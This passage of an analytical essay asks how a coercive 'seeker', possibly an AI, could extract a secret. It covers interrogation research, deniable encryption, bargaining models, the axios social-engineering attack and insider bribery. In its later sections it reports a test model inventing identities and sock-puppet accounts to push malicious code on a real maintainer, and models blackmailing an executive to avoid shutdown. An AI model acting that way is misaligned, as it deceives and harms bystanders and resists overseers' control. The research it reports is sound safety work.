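Recordings of real interviews support the same conclusion. In *The impact of rapport on intelligence yield*, Alison and colleagues analysed 418 police interviews with terrorism suspects. Interviewers who used techniques from motivational interviewing, a counselling method that respects a person's right to decide, got better behaviour from suspects and learned more. Interviewers who were even slightly hostile or clumsy learned less. The same researchers later analysed 804 tapes of interviews with 75 suspects in Britain, and the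 University of Liverpool's *Compassionate approach to interrogation more effective, study shows* reports that compassion was again more effective.

Meissner, Surmon-Bohr and colleagues review a US government research programme that spent more than $15 million studying interrogation in *Developing an Evidence-Based Perspective on Interrogation*. In the criminal interrogations that the programme's researchers observed, suspects tended to cooperate when interviewers built rapport and to deny when interviewers confronted them. The suspects' behaviour may partly explain the interviewers', since an interviewer is more likely to confront a suspect who keeps denying everything and finds it easier to be pleasant to one who is already helping.

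The police officers in these studies were not allowed to beat suspects, so it is hard to know how much a kidnapper would gain by being friendly, especially to a victim who has already been threatened with a knife. But on this evidence, a patient seeker has little reason to prefer cruelty, and an AI could be more patient than any human interrogator. Friendly questioning would spare Mara the violence but would not protect her secret, since a seeker who got the passphrase that way could still open the vault.

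### Decoys and deniable encryption

A holder who expects to be forced to reveal a secret can prepare something harmless to give up instead. With deniable encryption, one password opens a decoy and another opens the real secret, and someone who has only the first password cannot prove that the second exists.

VeraCrypt, a free program for encrypting disks, does this with a hidden volume. It creates an encrypted container and fills all of it with random-looking data. The holder puts some plausible files in the container, such as old tax returns, and protects them with the decoy password. The real files go into the container's empty space under a different password. Properly encrypted data looks random, so the hidden files look like empty space. If a robber demands the password, the holder gives the decoy.

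The disguise can fail if the computer keeps a list of recently opened files that includes hidden ones. A seeker who copies the disk twice, a month apart, may also notice that the supposedly empty space has changed. The decoy also has to match what the seeker expects to find. Some cryptocurrency wallets let the owner add a passphrase that opens a separate, hidden wallet, but a robber who has bought the owner's tax records will know that the $500 in the decoy is not everything. The killings in the United Arab Emirates suggest that a decoy containing too little money may put the owner in more danger than having no decoy.

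A deeper objection to deniable encryption is that the holder can never prove she has nothing left to reveal. When she gives up one password, the seeker asks for the next. This is the ratchet effect again, except that an honest holder with no hidden files cannot end the demands by telling everything. Critics conclude that deniable encryption gives a coercer no reason to stop.

Baliga and Ely's model suggests that this is true of some coercers and not others. In the simplest version of the model, a seeker who has opened the decoy gains from continuing only if he thinks the probability of a hidden volume is at least *c*/(Δ + *c*). Suppose that 30% of the program's users have a hidden volume and that the decoy gives no clue, so his estimate stays at 30%. If hurting the holder is as bad for the seeker as it is for her (*c* = Δ), the threshold is 50%, and he stops. If it is only a tenth as bad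 for him, the threshold is about 9%, and he continues. He then hurts the 70% of users who have no hidden volume as well as the 30% who do.

A decoy is therefore most useful against someone who is in a hurry, afraid of the police or reluctant to hurt people. It would do little against an AI that had little to lose by coercing people, unless the AI was nearly certain that nothing else was hidden. A decoy helps only if it satisfies the seeker, whereas a duress code also alerts other people. Someone who has nothing to hide and may have to prove it would be safer with a program that cannot create hidden volumes.

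## Whether a holder can trade a secret for safety

Mara could offer to give the seeker the passphrase if it leaves her unharmed. Both would gain, because violence is bad for the seeker and much worse for her. But one of them has to act first. If Mara gives up the passphrase first, the seeker will already have everything it wanted when it has to keep its promise, and if the seeker releases her first, she will no longer have a reason to talk.

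### Arrow's paradox

Anyone who sells information has a similar problem. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, pointed out that a buyer cannot tell what information is worth until he knows it, and once he knows it he has no need to pay. The seller cannot take the information back from a buyer who doesn't pay, as he could with a car. A patent avoids this problem by letting an inventor publish an invention and still stop others from using it, but patents don't cover a passphrase or a hiding place.

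An ordinary contract may not help either. Anton and Yao (2002) explain in *The Sale of Ideas* that a court often cannot establish who told whom what, especially when the buyer could plausibly have had the same idea independently.

Mara avoids half of the paradox because the seeker knows roughly what is in the vault and can judge what the passphrase is worth without hearing it. The other half is worse for her than for an inventor, because she wants safety as well as money. A buyer can pay money in advance but cannot provide future safety in advance. Once Mara has told the secret, her safety depends on the seeker's promise, and nothing in the secret gives the seeker a reason to keep that promise.

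Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, describe the general problem with a small game. A buyer and a seller each get 1 if they don't trade and 3 if both do as they agreed. If only one cheats, that one gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so they don't trade. If a court will enforce their contract, a cheat has to pay damages and legal costs and ends up with 2, less than the 3 from honest trade. A holder who cannot go to court needs something else that makes cheating unprofitable.

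### Threatening to tell a rival

Anton and Yao (1994) argue in *Expropriation and Inventions* that an inventor can sometimes get paid even after revealing the whole invention. In their model, an inventor with little money and no patent shows the invention to one of two competing firms. That firm could then use it without paying, but it has a reason to pay because the inventor can still take the invention to its competitor.

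Suppose the invention earns 100 for a firm that has it alone, and 30 for each firm if both have it. The second firm would pay up to 30 for it, so the first has to offer the inventor about 30 to prevent the sale, and keeps about 70. Anton and Yao call this their "blackmail" model in *Markets for Partially Contractible Knowledge* (2005). They stress that the threat to sell to the second firm does not depend on spite. A cheated inventor would make money from that sale, so the first firm has good reason to believe the threat.

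This works only if there is a rival and courts will enforce a profit-sharing contract. It also assumes that the first firm will not kill the inventor. If killing the inventor would cost the firm less than 30, including the risk of punishment, the firm would save money by doing so instead of paying.

Mara could threaten to tell a rival only until the seeker changes the passphrase, which the seeker can do as soon as the vault opens. After that, what she knows is useless to everyone. The furnace technician could make the same threat for years, because the technician can still teach another owner after teaching the first. Someone who knows where a stolen painting is can threaten to tell a rival collector only until the buyer moves it.

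A seeker far stronger than the holder may also be far stronger than its own rivals. If the second firm could earn only 2 from the invention, the first would have to pay the inventor only about 2.

### Showing part of the secret

In Anton and Yao's 2002 model, the seller can also get paid by revealing part of the secret as evidence of how much is left.

Suppose two firms are trying to develop a product. Each has a 20% chance of success, and the product earns 100, but only for a firm that succeeds alone. A seller has know-how that would raise a firm's chance to 60%. The seller gives away enough of it to raise both firms to 40%, and they bid for the rest. The seller also puts up a stake of 10. Under the winning contract, the seller receives about 73 if the buyer succeeds alone and loses the stake otherwise. With all the know-how, the buyer succeeds alone 36% of the time, so the seller expects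 to earn 20.

A seller who knew only enough to reach 40% could reveal all of that knowledge, pretend to know more, and get the same contract. But this seller would collect the 73 only 24% of the time, lose the stake more often, and expect to earn 10. The seller would also expect to earn 10 by being honest, and so gains nothing by bluffing.

The seller's expected earnings come to

*L* × (*θ* ÷ *α* − 1),

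where *L* is the stake, *θ* (here not the AI's independence) is a firm's chance of success with all the know-how, and *α* (alpha) is its chance without any. The formula applies as long as the stake is small, below 20 in this example. If the seller can put up only 5, the earnings fall to 10, and the seller has to give away enough to raise both firms to 50%. A seller with no stake has to give everything away and earns nothing.

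A poor seller may be able to raise money to stake by selling something else first. Anton and Yao show in their 2005 paper that a seller who can legally protect part of an invention does better by selling that part first and staking the proceeds on the rest than by selling both together. The technician might patent a new sensor for the furnace, sell it, and stake the money on the claim that they know much more.

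Mara meets none of this model's conditions, since she has no competing bidders and no court, and half of her passphrase opens nothing. Revealing part of it would also suggest that she knows the rest. In Anton and Yao's market, this leads buyers to offer more, but a seeker who can use force may instead decide she is worth attacking.

### Selling in instalments

If a secret changes hands a piece at a time and the seeker can't use force, neither side can lose much at any step.

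But the trade can fail if both sides know which piece of the secret is the last. Once the seeker has that piece, it wants nothing more from the holder and has no reason to give anything in return. The holder expects this and withholds that piece. The piece before it then becomes the last one the holder would trade, so the same reasoning applies to it, and so on back to the first. Salib and Goldstein note that cooperation in their own model of repeated trade depends on there being no fixed last round.

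An informant who hears something new every week can keep trading secrets for safety, because the supply has no foreseeable end. Someone with a fixed stock might pretend that there is always more. That keeps the seeker interested, but a seeker who can use force will also keep demanding more after the stock has run out.

The holder can try to reveal the secret in parts, keeping back the last part until they are safe. A captive who knows where a painting is could name the town while still in the captor's car and the building only after reaching a police station. The captor would have to trust the captive to speak once safe, and there would have to be somewhere safe to go, which there might not be against a very powerful AI.

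### Letting a computer make the swap

Cryptography can let people exchange a secret and a payment at the same time, so neither has to go first and trust the other to follow. In 2016, the programmer Gregory Maxwell used this method to buy the solution to a Sudoku puzzle from another programmer, Sean Bowe, for a tenth of a bitcoin.

Mara could sell her passphrase in much the same way:

1. She encrypts the passphrase with a random key and sends the seeker the scrambled result, along with a hash of the key.
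2. She adds a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces the seeker that the scrambled text contains the right passphrase without revealing anything else about it.
3. The seeker locks the payment on a blockchain, a public record kept by many computers. The computers will release the money to Mara if she publishes a key that matches the hash before a deadline. If she doesn't, the seeker gets it back.
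4. Mara publishes the key to collect her money. The seeker reads the key and uses it to unscramble the passphrase. Other people can see the key too, but they don't have the scrambled text.

In 1999, the computer scientists Henning Pagnia and Felix Gärtner proved that two parties who distrust each other cannot guarantee a fair swap without a third party. Here, the computers that run the blockchain serve as the third party in place of a court. An AI that controlled most of those computers could cheat, so Mara needs a network that the seeker does not control.

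An older method needs no third party when both sides are trading secrets. Suppose the seeker offers Mara the key to a digital wallet that contains her payment. They exchange their secrets one bit (binary digit) at a time and prove that each bit is genuine. If one side stops early, the other has received almost as many bits and can guess the rest.

This is fair only if both have similar computers. Suppose the seeker stops when 50 bits of each secret remain. If it can make a trillion guesses a second, it will find the rest of the passphrase in about nine minutes on average. Mara's laptop, at a million guesses a second, would take an average of about 18 years to find the rest of the key to her payment.

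Even a perfect swap covers only what a computer can check and transfer. A computer can check a passphrase against the stored hash, although the proof takes much more computation if the hash is slow. It cannot check that a painting is in a certain barn or that a technician has taught a pupil well. The swap can deliver money to Mara, but it cannot stop the seeker from taking the money back at knifepoint or killing her.

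| Way to get paid | Does it need a rival? | Does it need a court or other enforcer? | Does the seeker have to keep needing the holder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell one buyer everything, then threaten to tell another | Yes | Yes, to enforce the contract on profits | No |
| Show a part to prove the value of the rest | Yes, to bid against the first buyer | Yes, to enforce the contract on results | Only until the sale |
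| Sell in instalments | No | No, if each piece is small | Yes |
| Swap by blockchain | No | Yes, a network the seeker does not control | No |

Of these methods, only selling the secret in instalments gives the seeker a lasting reason to keep the holder alive. If the holder threatens to tell a rival, the seeker has a reason to kill the holder.

### The kidnapper who would like to let go

A captor who wishes a captive no harm may still be afraid to release them, as in Schelling's story of the kidnapper and his prisoner.

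Suppose a thief has emptied the vault and has to decide what to do with Mara. If he frees her, there is a 40% chance that she will help the police catch him. He counts being caught as a loss of 50, so freeing her gives him an expected loss of 20. He counts killing her as a loss of 15, because the police would search harder and a court would punish him more severely. He therefore kills her, although he would free her if he could be sure of her silence. Her promise would not reassure him, because she would gain by breaking it once she was free.

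Schelling's remedy is for Mara to confess something shameful or commit a compromising act, which the thief could expose if she went to the police. If she would gain 10 by going to the police and lose 25 by being exposed, she will keep quiet. However, people are likely to forgive something a captor forced her to do, so the threat may not deter her. A real secret from her past would work better, if she has one and the thief believes it, but he could also use it later to demand something else from her.

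A captor whom the captive cannot identify risks less by releasing her. A thief who wears a mask throughout can release Mara more safely than one whose face she has seen. An AI that hired men through a messaging app might face even less risk, because she could describe only the men. The men would then have a reason to kill her, whatever the AI had promised. An AI too powerful for anyone to punish would have no need to silence her, but it would also lose nothing by breaking its word.

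### Trades that worked

Reinhard Gehlen ran the German army's intelligence on the Soviet Union during the Second World War. In early 1945, when defeat was certain, he had his files copied onto microfilm and buried them in the Alps in watertight drums. He surrendered to the Americans in May and offered them the files and his staff's expertise. They flew him to the United States for questioning, then sent him back to Germany to run a spy network for them. The network became West Germany's foreign intelligence service in 1956, and he led it until 1968.

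The Americans recovered the files in 1945, so the files cannot explain why the Americans protected Gehlen for the next two decades. They still needed fresh information about the Soviet Union and believed he could supply it, so his position was closer to the furnace technician's than to Mara's.

The scientists of Unit 731 had less to offer in the future. The Japanese army unit had killed thousands of prisoners in biological warfare experiments in occupied China. After the war, its commander, Shirō Ishii, asked the Americans for written immunity for himself and his colleagues in return for a full account of the experiments. American officials took the data and did not prosecute Ishii or his colleagues, and Ishii died at home in 1959.

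The Americans kept to this arrangement after they had the data, partly because they wanted nobody else to have it. The Soviet Union had asked to question Ishii, and American officials worried that a public trial would reveal the results to every country. Like the inventor, Ishii could still tell a rival what he knew. This protected him because the Americans preferred to keep him quiet by leaving him free, but another government might have killed him instead.

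In ordinary criminal cases, a court enforces the deal. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who had spied for Moscow for two decades, pleaded guilty in July 2001 and agreed to tell investigators what he had done. In return, prosecutors did not seek the death penalty, and his wife kept part of his pension. The judge did not sentence him to life in prison without parole until May 2002, so investigators had ten months to question him while he still had something to lose by lying.

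Gary Ridgway, the Green River Killer, was closer to being a sole holder, because only he knew where some of his victims lay. In 2003, he pleaded guilty to 48 murders in Washington state and led investigators to remains they had not found. In return, prosecutors agreed not to seek his execution. They could have broken the agreement only in public, before a judge, and doing so would have given later defendants less reason to trust them.

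These four traders all dealt with governments, which keep records, expect to make similar deals again, and could be held to account. Failed bargains also leave fewer records. If a thief promises to spare a captive and then kills them, nobody may hear of the promise. Some successful trades stay hidden too. The arrangement with Unit 731 became widely known only in the 1980s. The known cases therefore show that people can trade secrets for safety, but not how often they succeed.

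### Why bargains with an AI may fail

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the economics of war to conflict between people and AI. He starts from the fact that fighting destroys things both sides want. If each side has a 50% chance of winning everything and a war would destroy 20% of it, each can expect 40% from fighting. A peaceful deal would let them share the 20% that war would destroy, so both should prefer one.

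The deal becomes impossible if the two sides are too optimistic. If each believes it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects fighting to yield 56% of what is at stake, and no division can give both that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is especially likely between humans and AIs. Scores on AI tests do not translate into chances of winning a conflict, and there has never been a war of this kind to learn from. People also have little insight into how AI systems reach their decisions, and may assume that an AI will always obey.

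Mara's case is less uncertain in one way, because the seeker can test the passphrase at once. But she may not know whether an AI can get into the vault without her, and the AI may not know how much pain she can stand. If she thinks it needs her and it thinks she will give in quickly, each will demand too much.

Goldstein's other concern is that the two sides may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal. An AI that grows more capable can demand better terms next year, so people have little reason to believe what it promises today. Sometimes the deal itself also changes the balance of power. Goldstein's example is the Golan Heights, high ground that gives a military advantage to whoever holds it. An agreement that lets people switch an AI off has the same problem, because it weakens the AI in every later dispute. Mara faces this problem on a smaller scale, because the deal requires her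 to give up the passphrase, her only source of bargaining power.

AI might also make promises easier to trust. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, highly capable AIs might let others inspect copies of themselves. A human kidnapper cannot let Mara read his mind to check that he means to release her, but an AI captor might let her inspect a copy of itself. She would need help to understand the copy, probably from another AI that she would also have to trust. She would also need to know that the copy matched the system she was dealing with, and that the system would not change after she talked.

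### Giving AIs the right to make contracts

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make ordinary contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, to give misaligned AIs less reason to attack humans. Companies can switch off or retrain the AI systems they own, so a misaligned AI that expects this has little to lose by attacking first. If an AI and humanity signed a treaty not to destroy each other and either side broke it, there might be no courts left to hear the case. But a court could enforce a smaller deal, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in exchange for computing time.

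In one model, a successful surprise attack is worth 5,000 to the attacker and ends the game, while each honest trade is worth 3 to both sides. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than it would have earned by attacking at the start.

This calculation values a trade in the distant future as much as a trade today. Salib and Goldstein say that relaxing this assumption would generally just mean more trades are needed. But if each trade is worth 3 and the AI values each one at 99.9% of the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000 to it, which is less than attacking is worth. To prefer trading, it has to value each trade at more than 99.94% of the one before. A patient AI might do so, and trades that grew more valuable over time would also make trading more attractive.

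The right to sue over violence matters because, without it, a contract offer can amount to a threat. Salib and Goldstein give the example of Portugal's Inquisition, which singled out rich Jewish merchants to extort their wealth. The merchants could buy and sell, but their success made them targets because the law did not protect them from people who wanted their money.

Contract rights for AIs would help some secret holders more than others. If an AI owned property, the furnace technician could sue it for unpaid wages, so the AI would have something to lose by cheating. Mara could not sue if she sold access to a vault that belonged to her organisation, because courts do not enforce contracts to help with a theft. Salib and Goldstein accept that trade in a resource protects people only until the resource is handed over. They expect lasting protection to come from work that AIs continue to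 find useful.

Salib and Goldstein limit the proposal to AIs of roughly human power. An AI that could overpower humanity with little loss to itself, and had nothing to gain from human work, would have no reason to respect a contract. If the first AIs considered for rights were that strong, granting or refusing those rights would make no difference. Salib and Goldstein think an AI would have to be extremely powerful to reach this point. Goldstein's model of war has the same limit, and he compares AIs beyond it to people who step on anthills.

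Mohseni replies that legal rights keep the peace only while trade is worth more to the AI than breaking the rules, and that the gains from trade disappear as the AI stops needing people. Some device might hold the AI to its promises, but it would have to keep working against an AI that may learn to outwit it. Mohseni therefore recommends building such devices while people still have leverage. Mara would likewise have to secure any guarantee before she gave up the passphrase.

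## Whether a holder can be deceived, bribed or pressured

The trades described so far assume that Mara knows somebody wants her passphrase. If she thinks she is only logging in to check a file, she cannot use her leverage by naming a price or threatening to tell a rival. A seeker who can deceive her therefore has good reason to hide that anyone wants the passphrase.

Take the seeker who cannot use force and would pay Mara 30 for her help, keeping 70. Before it makes an offer, it could try a trick that costs 5 and works 40% of the time. If the trick works, the seeker gets the full 100. If it fails and Mara never learns who was behind it, the seeker can still make its offer. Its expected payoff is

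0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 70 − 5 = 77,

which is more than 70, so it tries the trick first. Mara's expected income falls from 30 to 18. A trick of this kind is worth trying whenever its chance of success multiplied by her price is more than it costs. A holder who can charge a high price is therefore also more worth deceiving.

If a failed trick exposed the seeker and Mara then refused to deal, the seeker would have to go back to guessing, which is worth 40 to it. The trick would then be worth the risk only if it worked more than 58% of the time. A false identity helps even when the trick fails, because the seeker can drop that identity and come back as someone else.

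Some holders reveal information without noticing. Hanns Scharff, a German air force interrogator in the Second World War, chatted with captured Allied airmen as if he already knew their secrets and let them add or correct details. The Swedish psychologist Pär Anders Granhag and his colleagues later tested this approach in experiments and found that people tended to underestimate how much new information they had revealed. The approach works better for learning a hiding place than a passphrase, since few people mention part of a passphrase in passing.

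### The axios attack

Axios is a free component that programmers build into websites and apps to fetch data over the internet. Programmers download it nearly 100 million times a week according to The Hacker News, or more than 300 million times according to Techzine's *Axios supply chain attack victim posts postmortem to prevent a repeat*. In March 2026, attackers took over the account that Axios's lead maintainer, Jason Saayman, used to publish new versions.

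The security researcher Solar Designer (2026) quotes Saayman's account of the attack at length in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack*. About two weeks beforehand, someone posing as a company's founder contacted Saayman. The company was real, and the attackers had copied both the business and the founder's likeness. They invited him to a workspace with the company's branding on Slack, an office messaging service. Its channels contained what looked like the company's LinkedIn posts, and its members seemed to include company staff and several other maintainers of free software.

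The attackers then arranged a video meeting that a group of people seemed to attend. Saayman saw a message that something on his computer was out of date. He installed the missing item, assuming it had to do with the meeting software, and this gave the attackers control of his computer.

At 00:21 UTC on 31 March, the attackers published a version of axios that contained malware, and a second one about 40 minutes later. Programmers who noticed posted public warnings, which the attackers deleted using Saayman's account. A fellow maintainer alerted npm, the service that distributes axios, but could not lock the attackers out because, as Datadog Security Labs explains, the hijacked account had higher permissions. npm removed both versions at 03:15, just under three hours after the first appeared.

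The attackers chose Saayman because his account let them reach the computers of everyone who installed the new versions. The Hacker News attributes the attack to UNC1069, a North Korean group. A security researcher it quotes says these attackers used to target cryptocurrency founders and investors, and would take over one victim's accounts to approach the next. Saayman did not hold a unique secret, since npm could cancel his credentials and issue new ones. But like Mara, he had access that was worth far more to a stranger than anything else he owned.

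They also tailored the approach to his work. A maintainer of popular software can expect messages from companies that depend on it, and the names of other maintainers in the workspace made it look like he belonged there. He had spent days with people who seemed to be colleagues before the false update appeared.

The same attackers failed with at least six other well-known maintainers. One of them, Pelle Wessman, accepted an invitation to record a podcast, but refused to install an app when the recording site showed an error. The attackers then asked him to type a command, and when he refused that too, they erased the conversation and disappeared. When Jean Burellier declined an update and suggested meeting another day, they removed him from their workspace. The attackers lost very little from these refusals, as in the example where Mara never traces the trick. They succeeded in one of the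 seven named attempts, but that may overstate how often people resist, because victims who suspected nothing would not have reported anything.

The attackers didn't ask Saayman for a password. The malware took the credentials from his computer, so a strict rule never to reveal a password would not have saved his account. Techzine notes that he also used two-factor authentication, which requires further proof of identity at login, but it didn't help once the attackers controlled the machine. On Mara's laptop, such malware would have to wait for her to log in.

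### Bribing people with access

A bribed holder at least knows that she is selling something. The 30 that Mara charged in the earlier examples was a bribe, because the vault belongs to her organisation. How much a holder can get depends on whether she knows what her help is worth, and people with access often don't.

Some criminals look for insiders openly. The security company Flashpoint (2026) collected 91,321 posts in 2025 that tried to recruit insiders or offered insiders' services, though one advertiser may be responsible for many of them. Others approach employees directly. New Zealand's security service (NZSIS) observes in *New Zealand's Security Threat Environment* that many insiders act after a period of pressure or unusual behaviour. Recruiters would benefit from looking for the same signs, which AI makes easier to find.

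Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017) covers one of the larger collections of cases, about 1,100 people who misused their access. Outsiders had recruited or induced 157 of them (14%), and 238 (21%) worked with at least one outsider. Including those who worked only with colleagues, 299 had accomplices, so nearly three quarters apparently acted alone. Only 51 (4.6%) showed signs of being disgruntled, though case files may often leave out how someone felt about their employer.

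Britain's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure published a smaller study of just over 120 insider cases in 2013. Money was the main motive in 47% of cases and ideology in 20%. Loyalty to friends, family or a country accounted for 14%, a wish for recognition for another 14%, and revenge for 6%. In about three quarters of cases, the insider began unprompted. The study did not list coercion as a motive, but the Northern Bank robbers forced two officials to help them by holding their families hostage.

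Both studies include only people who went through with it, so they do not show how often employees refuse an offer, which is what Mara's organisation would want to know.

Attackers bribed Coinbase support workers in India who were employed by a contractor, TaskUs. Coinbase's chief executive said the attackers went from agent to agent "looking for a weak link", according to a transcript published by the law firm Silver Miller. The workers earned between $500 and $700 a month, according to *Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach* (Weiss and Roberts, 2025).

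Customers suing TaskUs allege that one employee photographed up to 200 customer records a day and sold them for $200 each, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *TaskUs Employees Behind Coinbase Breach, US Court Filing Alleges*. They also allege the employee recruited supervisors and team leaders. TaskUs has said only that it identified two people who illegally accessed a client's information, and that a much broader criminal campaign had recruited them. Police in India arrested a former support agent in December 2025, according to Today's General Counsel's *Coinbase Data Breach Leads to Support Agent's Arrest in India* (2026).

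If the allegation is right, the employee made about a third of a month's pay from each record. Coinbase expected the breach to cost it between $180 million and $400 million, or roughly $2,600 to $5,800 for each of the 69,000 or so customers affected. The employee's alleged price per record was less than a tenth of that expected loss per customer. A low-paid insider may judge a bribe by their wages rather than by what the buyer stands to gain, and many other people could have sold the same records.

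Bribery also made deception possible. Coinbase's *Protecting Our Customers* (2025) states that the insiders exposed no passwords, private keys or funds. But the criminals bought enough personal detail to phone customers, pose as Coinbase staff and persuade them to send their cryptocurrency. A self-described member of the group told Weiss and Roberts in messages that the people who bribed the agents passed the data to others who specialised in these calls.

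The attackers demanded $20 million from Coinbase to keep quiet. Coinbase refused and offered the same sum for information leading to their arrest and conviction. That gave everyone who had helped with the theft, including the insiders, a reason to betray the others.

Bribery is harder in one way when Mara is the only holder, because a seeker who needs her passphrase has only one person to try. If each of 50 support agents has a 5% chance of accepting a bribe, the chance that at least one accepts is about 92%. If Mara is as honest as the average agent, the chance that she accepts is 5%. But a seeker with only one possible seller can put its whole budget into a single offer, and can wait for a year in which she is in debt or has quarrelled with her employer.

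### What an AI did when it needed someone's approval

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests what advanced AI models can do, gave seven models a hacking exercise in which they had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions that models took, across 10 of 122 runs, against real people and organisations unconnected to the exercise. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

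In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to press one of them to accept the code. When someone challenged the submission, the model edited what it had posted so that it looked harmless, and considered starting again under another name. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real harm.

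SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that a bystander, 24-year-old Texas student Sinan Can Demir, warned the maintainer that the code was malicious. The model used two accounts to argue against him. Demir did not know he was arguing with an AI and began to doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code in isolation, with an AI model's help, and confirmed that it was malicious.

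The maintainer had no secret that the model could have used. SC Media reports that Mythos 5 targeted the project on the mistaken assumption that it would give the model control of a system in the exercise. An AI can therefore pick the wrong target, as wrench attackers do. The model presented the code to the maintainer as a useful improvement and never told him what it was trying to get from him, so he could not judge what his cooperation was worth.

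AISI had deliberately made the test permissive by giving the models open internet access and switching off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the exercise appear impossible to solve by legitimate means. AISI had not told the models to avoid deceiving people, because it had not expected to need to. But some of the behaviour also occurred in runs where the model had everything it needed to solve the exercise legitimately.

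One possible explanation is that Mythos 5 thought the maintainer was part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident with simulated tools. They edited the model's summary of its own earlier work to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and outside its task, but even after 16 edits it carried on attacking in every replay. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

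The researchers call this "motivated reasoning". Mythos 5 often gave bad arguments that the maintainer was fictional, and these arguments always favoured carrying on. This is discouraging for a holder, because even if Mara convinced such an AI that she was real and that it would harm her, it might agree when asked and still keep trying to deceive her.

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios of the same kind. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The rate was 8% for Claude Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1% or less for the other four. Kumari reports a similar contrast in Anthropic's separate replays, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of those replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models.

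Anthropic's newer models did much better in the scenarios, but they also suspected more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear how they would act without that suspicion. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, might behave better when it believes that real people are involved, since it stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated. The Mythos 5 replays are a reason not to count on that.

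When the models held back, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly did so because they ran into practical obstacles or expected to, while the others mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. A model that stops only because it cannot open an email account may go further once it can open one.

### Threatening to expose something

A seeker can also pressure Mara without touching her, by threatening to reveal something she wants to hide. Schelling's prisoner would have to volunteer a shameful secret, but a seeker who finds one in Mara's emails can use it without her consent.

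*Agentic Misalignment*, an experiment Anthropic published in June 2025, tested whether AI models would resort to blackmail. Researchers gave each model control of a fictional company's email. The messages showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid the shutdown, so these rates do not predict how often a model would blackmail someone in ordinary use.

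Opus 4 also resorted to blackmail more often when it concluded that the situation was real (55% of those runs) than when it concluded that it was being tested (about 7%).

These models are now old, and Anthropic has since reported that its models stopped blackmailing people in this test, beginning with Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025. The scenario had become famous by then, and newer models are better at recognising tests. Mythos 5, which came out in 2026, deceived real people in a situation that nobody had designed to provoke it.

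A threat of this kind would lower Mara's price even if the seeker never carried it out. Suppose exposure would harm her by 25 and cost the seeker 1. If they fail to agree, the seeker exposes her and has to guess the passphrase, which leaves the seeker with 39 and Mara with −25. A deal is worth 100 in total, so it creates a surplus of 86. Splitting that surplus equally gives the seeker 82 and Mara 18, instead of the 30 she would get without the threat.

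This assumes that Mara believes the threat, and she has some reason not to. Force might get the seeker into the vault, but once she had refused, exposing her would gain the seeker nothing and give up its only leverage over her. The seeker could make the threat more believable by setting a program to publish the secret unless she gave in by a deadline.

### Experiments on persuasion and phishing

In December 2025, AISI and university researchers published the largest experiment on AI persuasion in *Science*. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 AI models for several minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The most persuasive set-up moved opinions by about 16 points on average compared with a control group. It worked mainly by packing the conversation with factual claims, many of them wrong. Tailoring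 the argument to the person added less than one point.

The axios attackers took great trouble to tailor their approach to Saayman because they needed a believable reason for a stranger to contact him, and only details from his own life could supply one. They weren't trying to change his opinions, so the attack doesn't seem to conflict with the previous finding.

People in the political experiment lost nothing by changing their minds. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, describes an online quiz in which about 1,200 people could earn money for correct answers, so they had a reason to resist persuasion. Some answered while a persuader argued for a particular option, which might be wrong. People followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's suggestions about 8 percentage points more often than those of human persuaders,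 who earned a bonus for success.

A study by Xiao Zhan and colleagues, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, comes closer to Mara's situation because the AI was trying to obtain information. The researchers randomly assigned 502 people to chatbots, some of which had hidden instructions to collect personal details. Those chatbots obtained significantly more details than ordinary ones. The most effective were sympathetic and offered supposed confidences in return, which raised little suspicion. A friendly AI might learn about Mara's family, debts and habits this way, which would help a seeker plan a bribe or a trick. However, the volunteers had no strong reason to hide these details, and most people guard a passphrase more closely than their age or job.

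In a study from late 2024, Fred Heiding and colleagues had AI models research 101 volunteers online and write each of them a personal phishing email. In response, 54% clicked the link, the same share as for emails written by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary spam. In 2025, Heiding worked with the news agency Reuters to send AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and about 11% clicked. The two groups and their emails were too different for the gap to show a trend.

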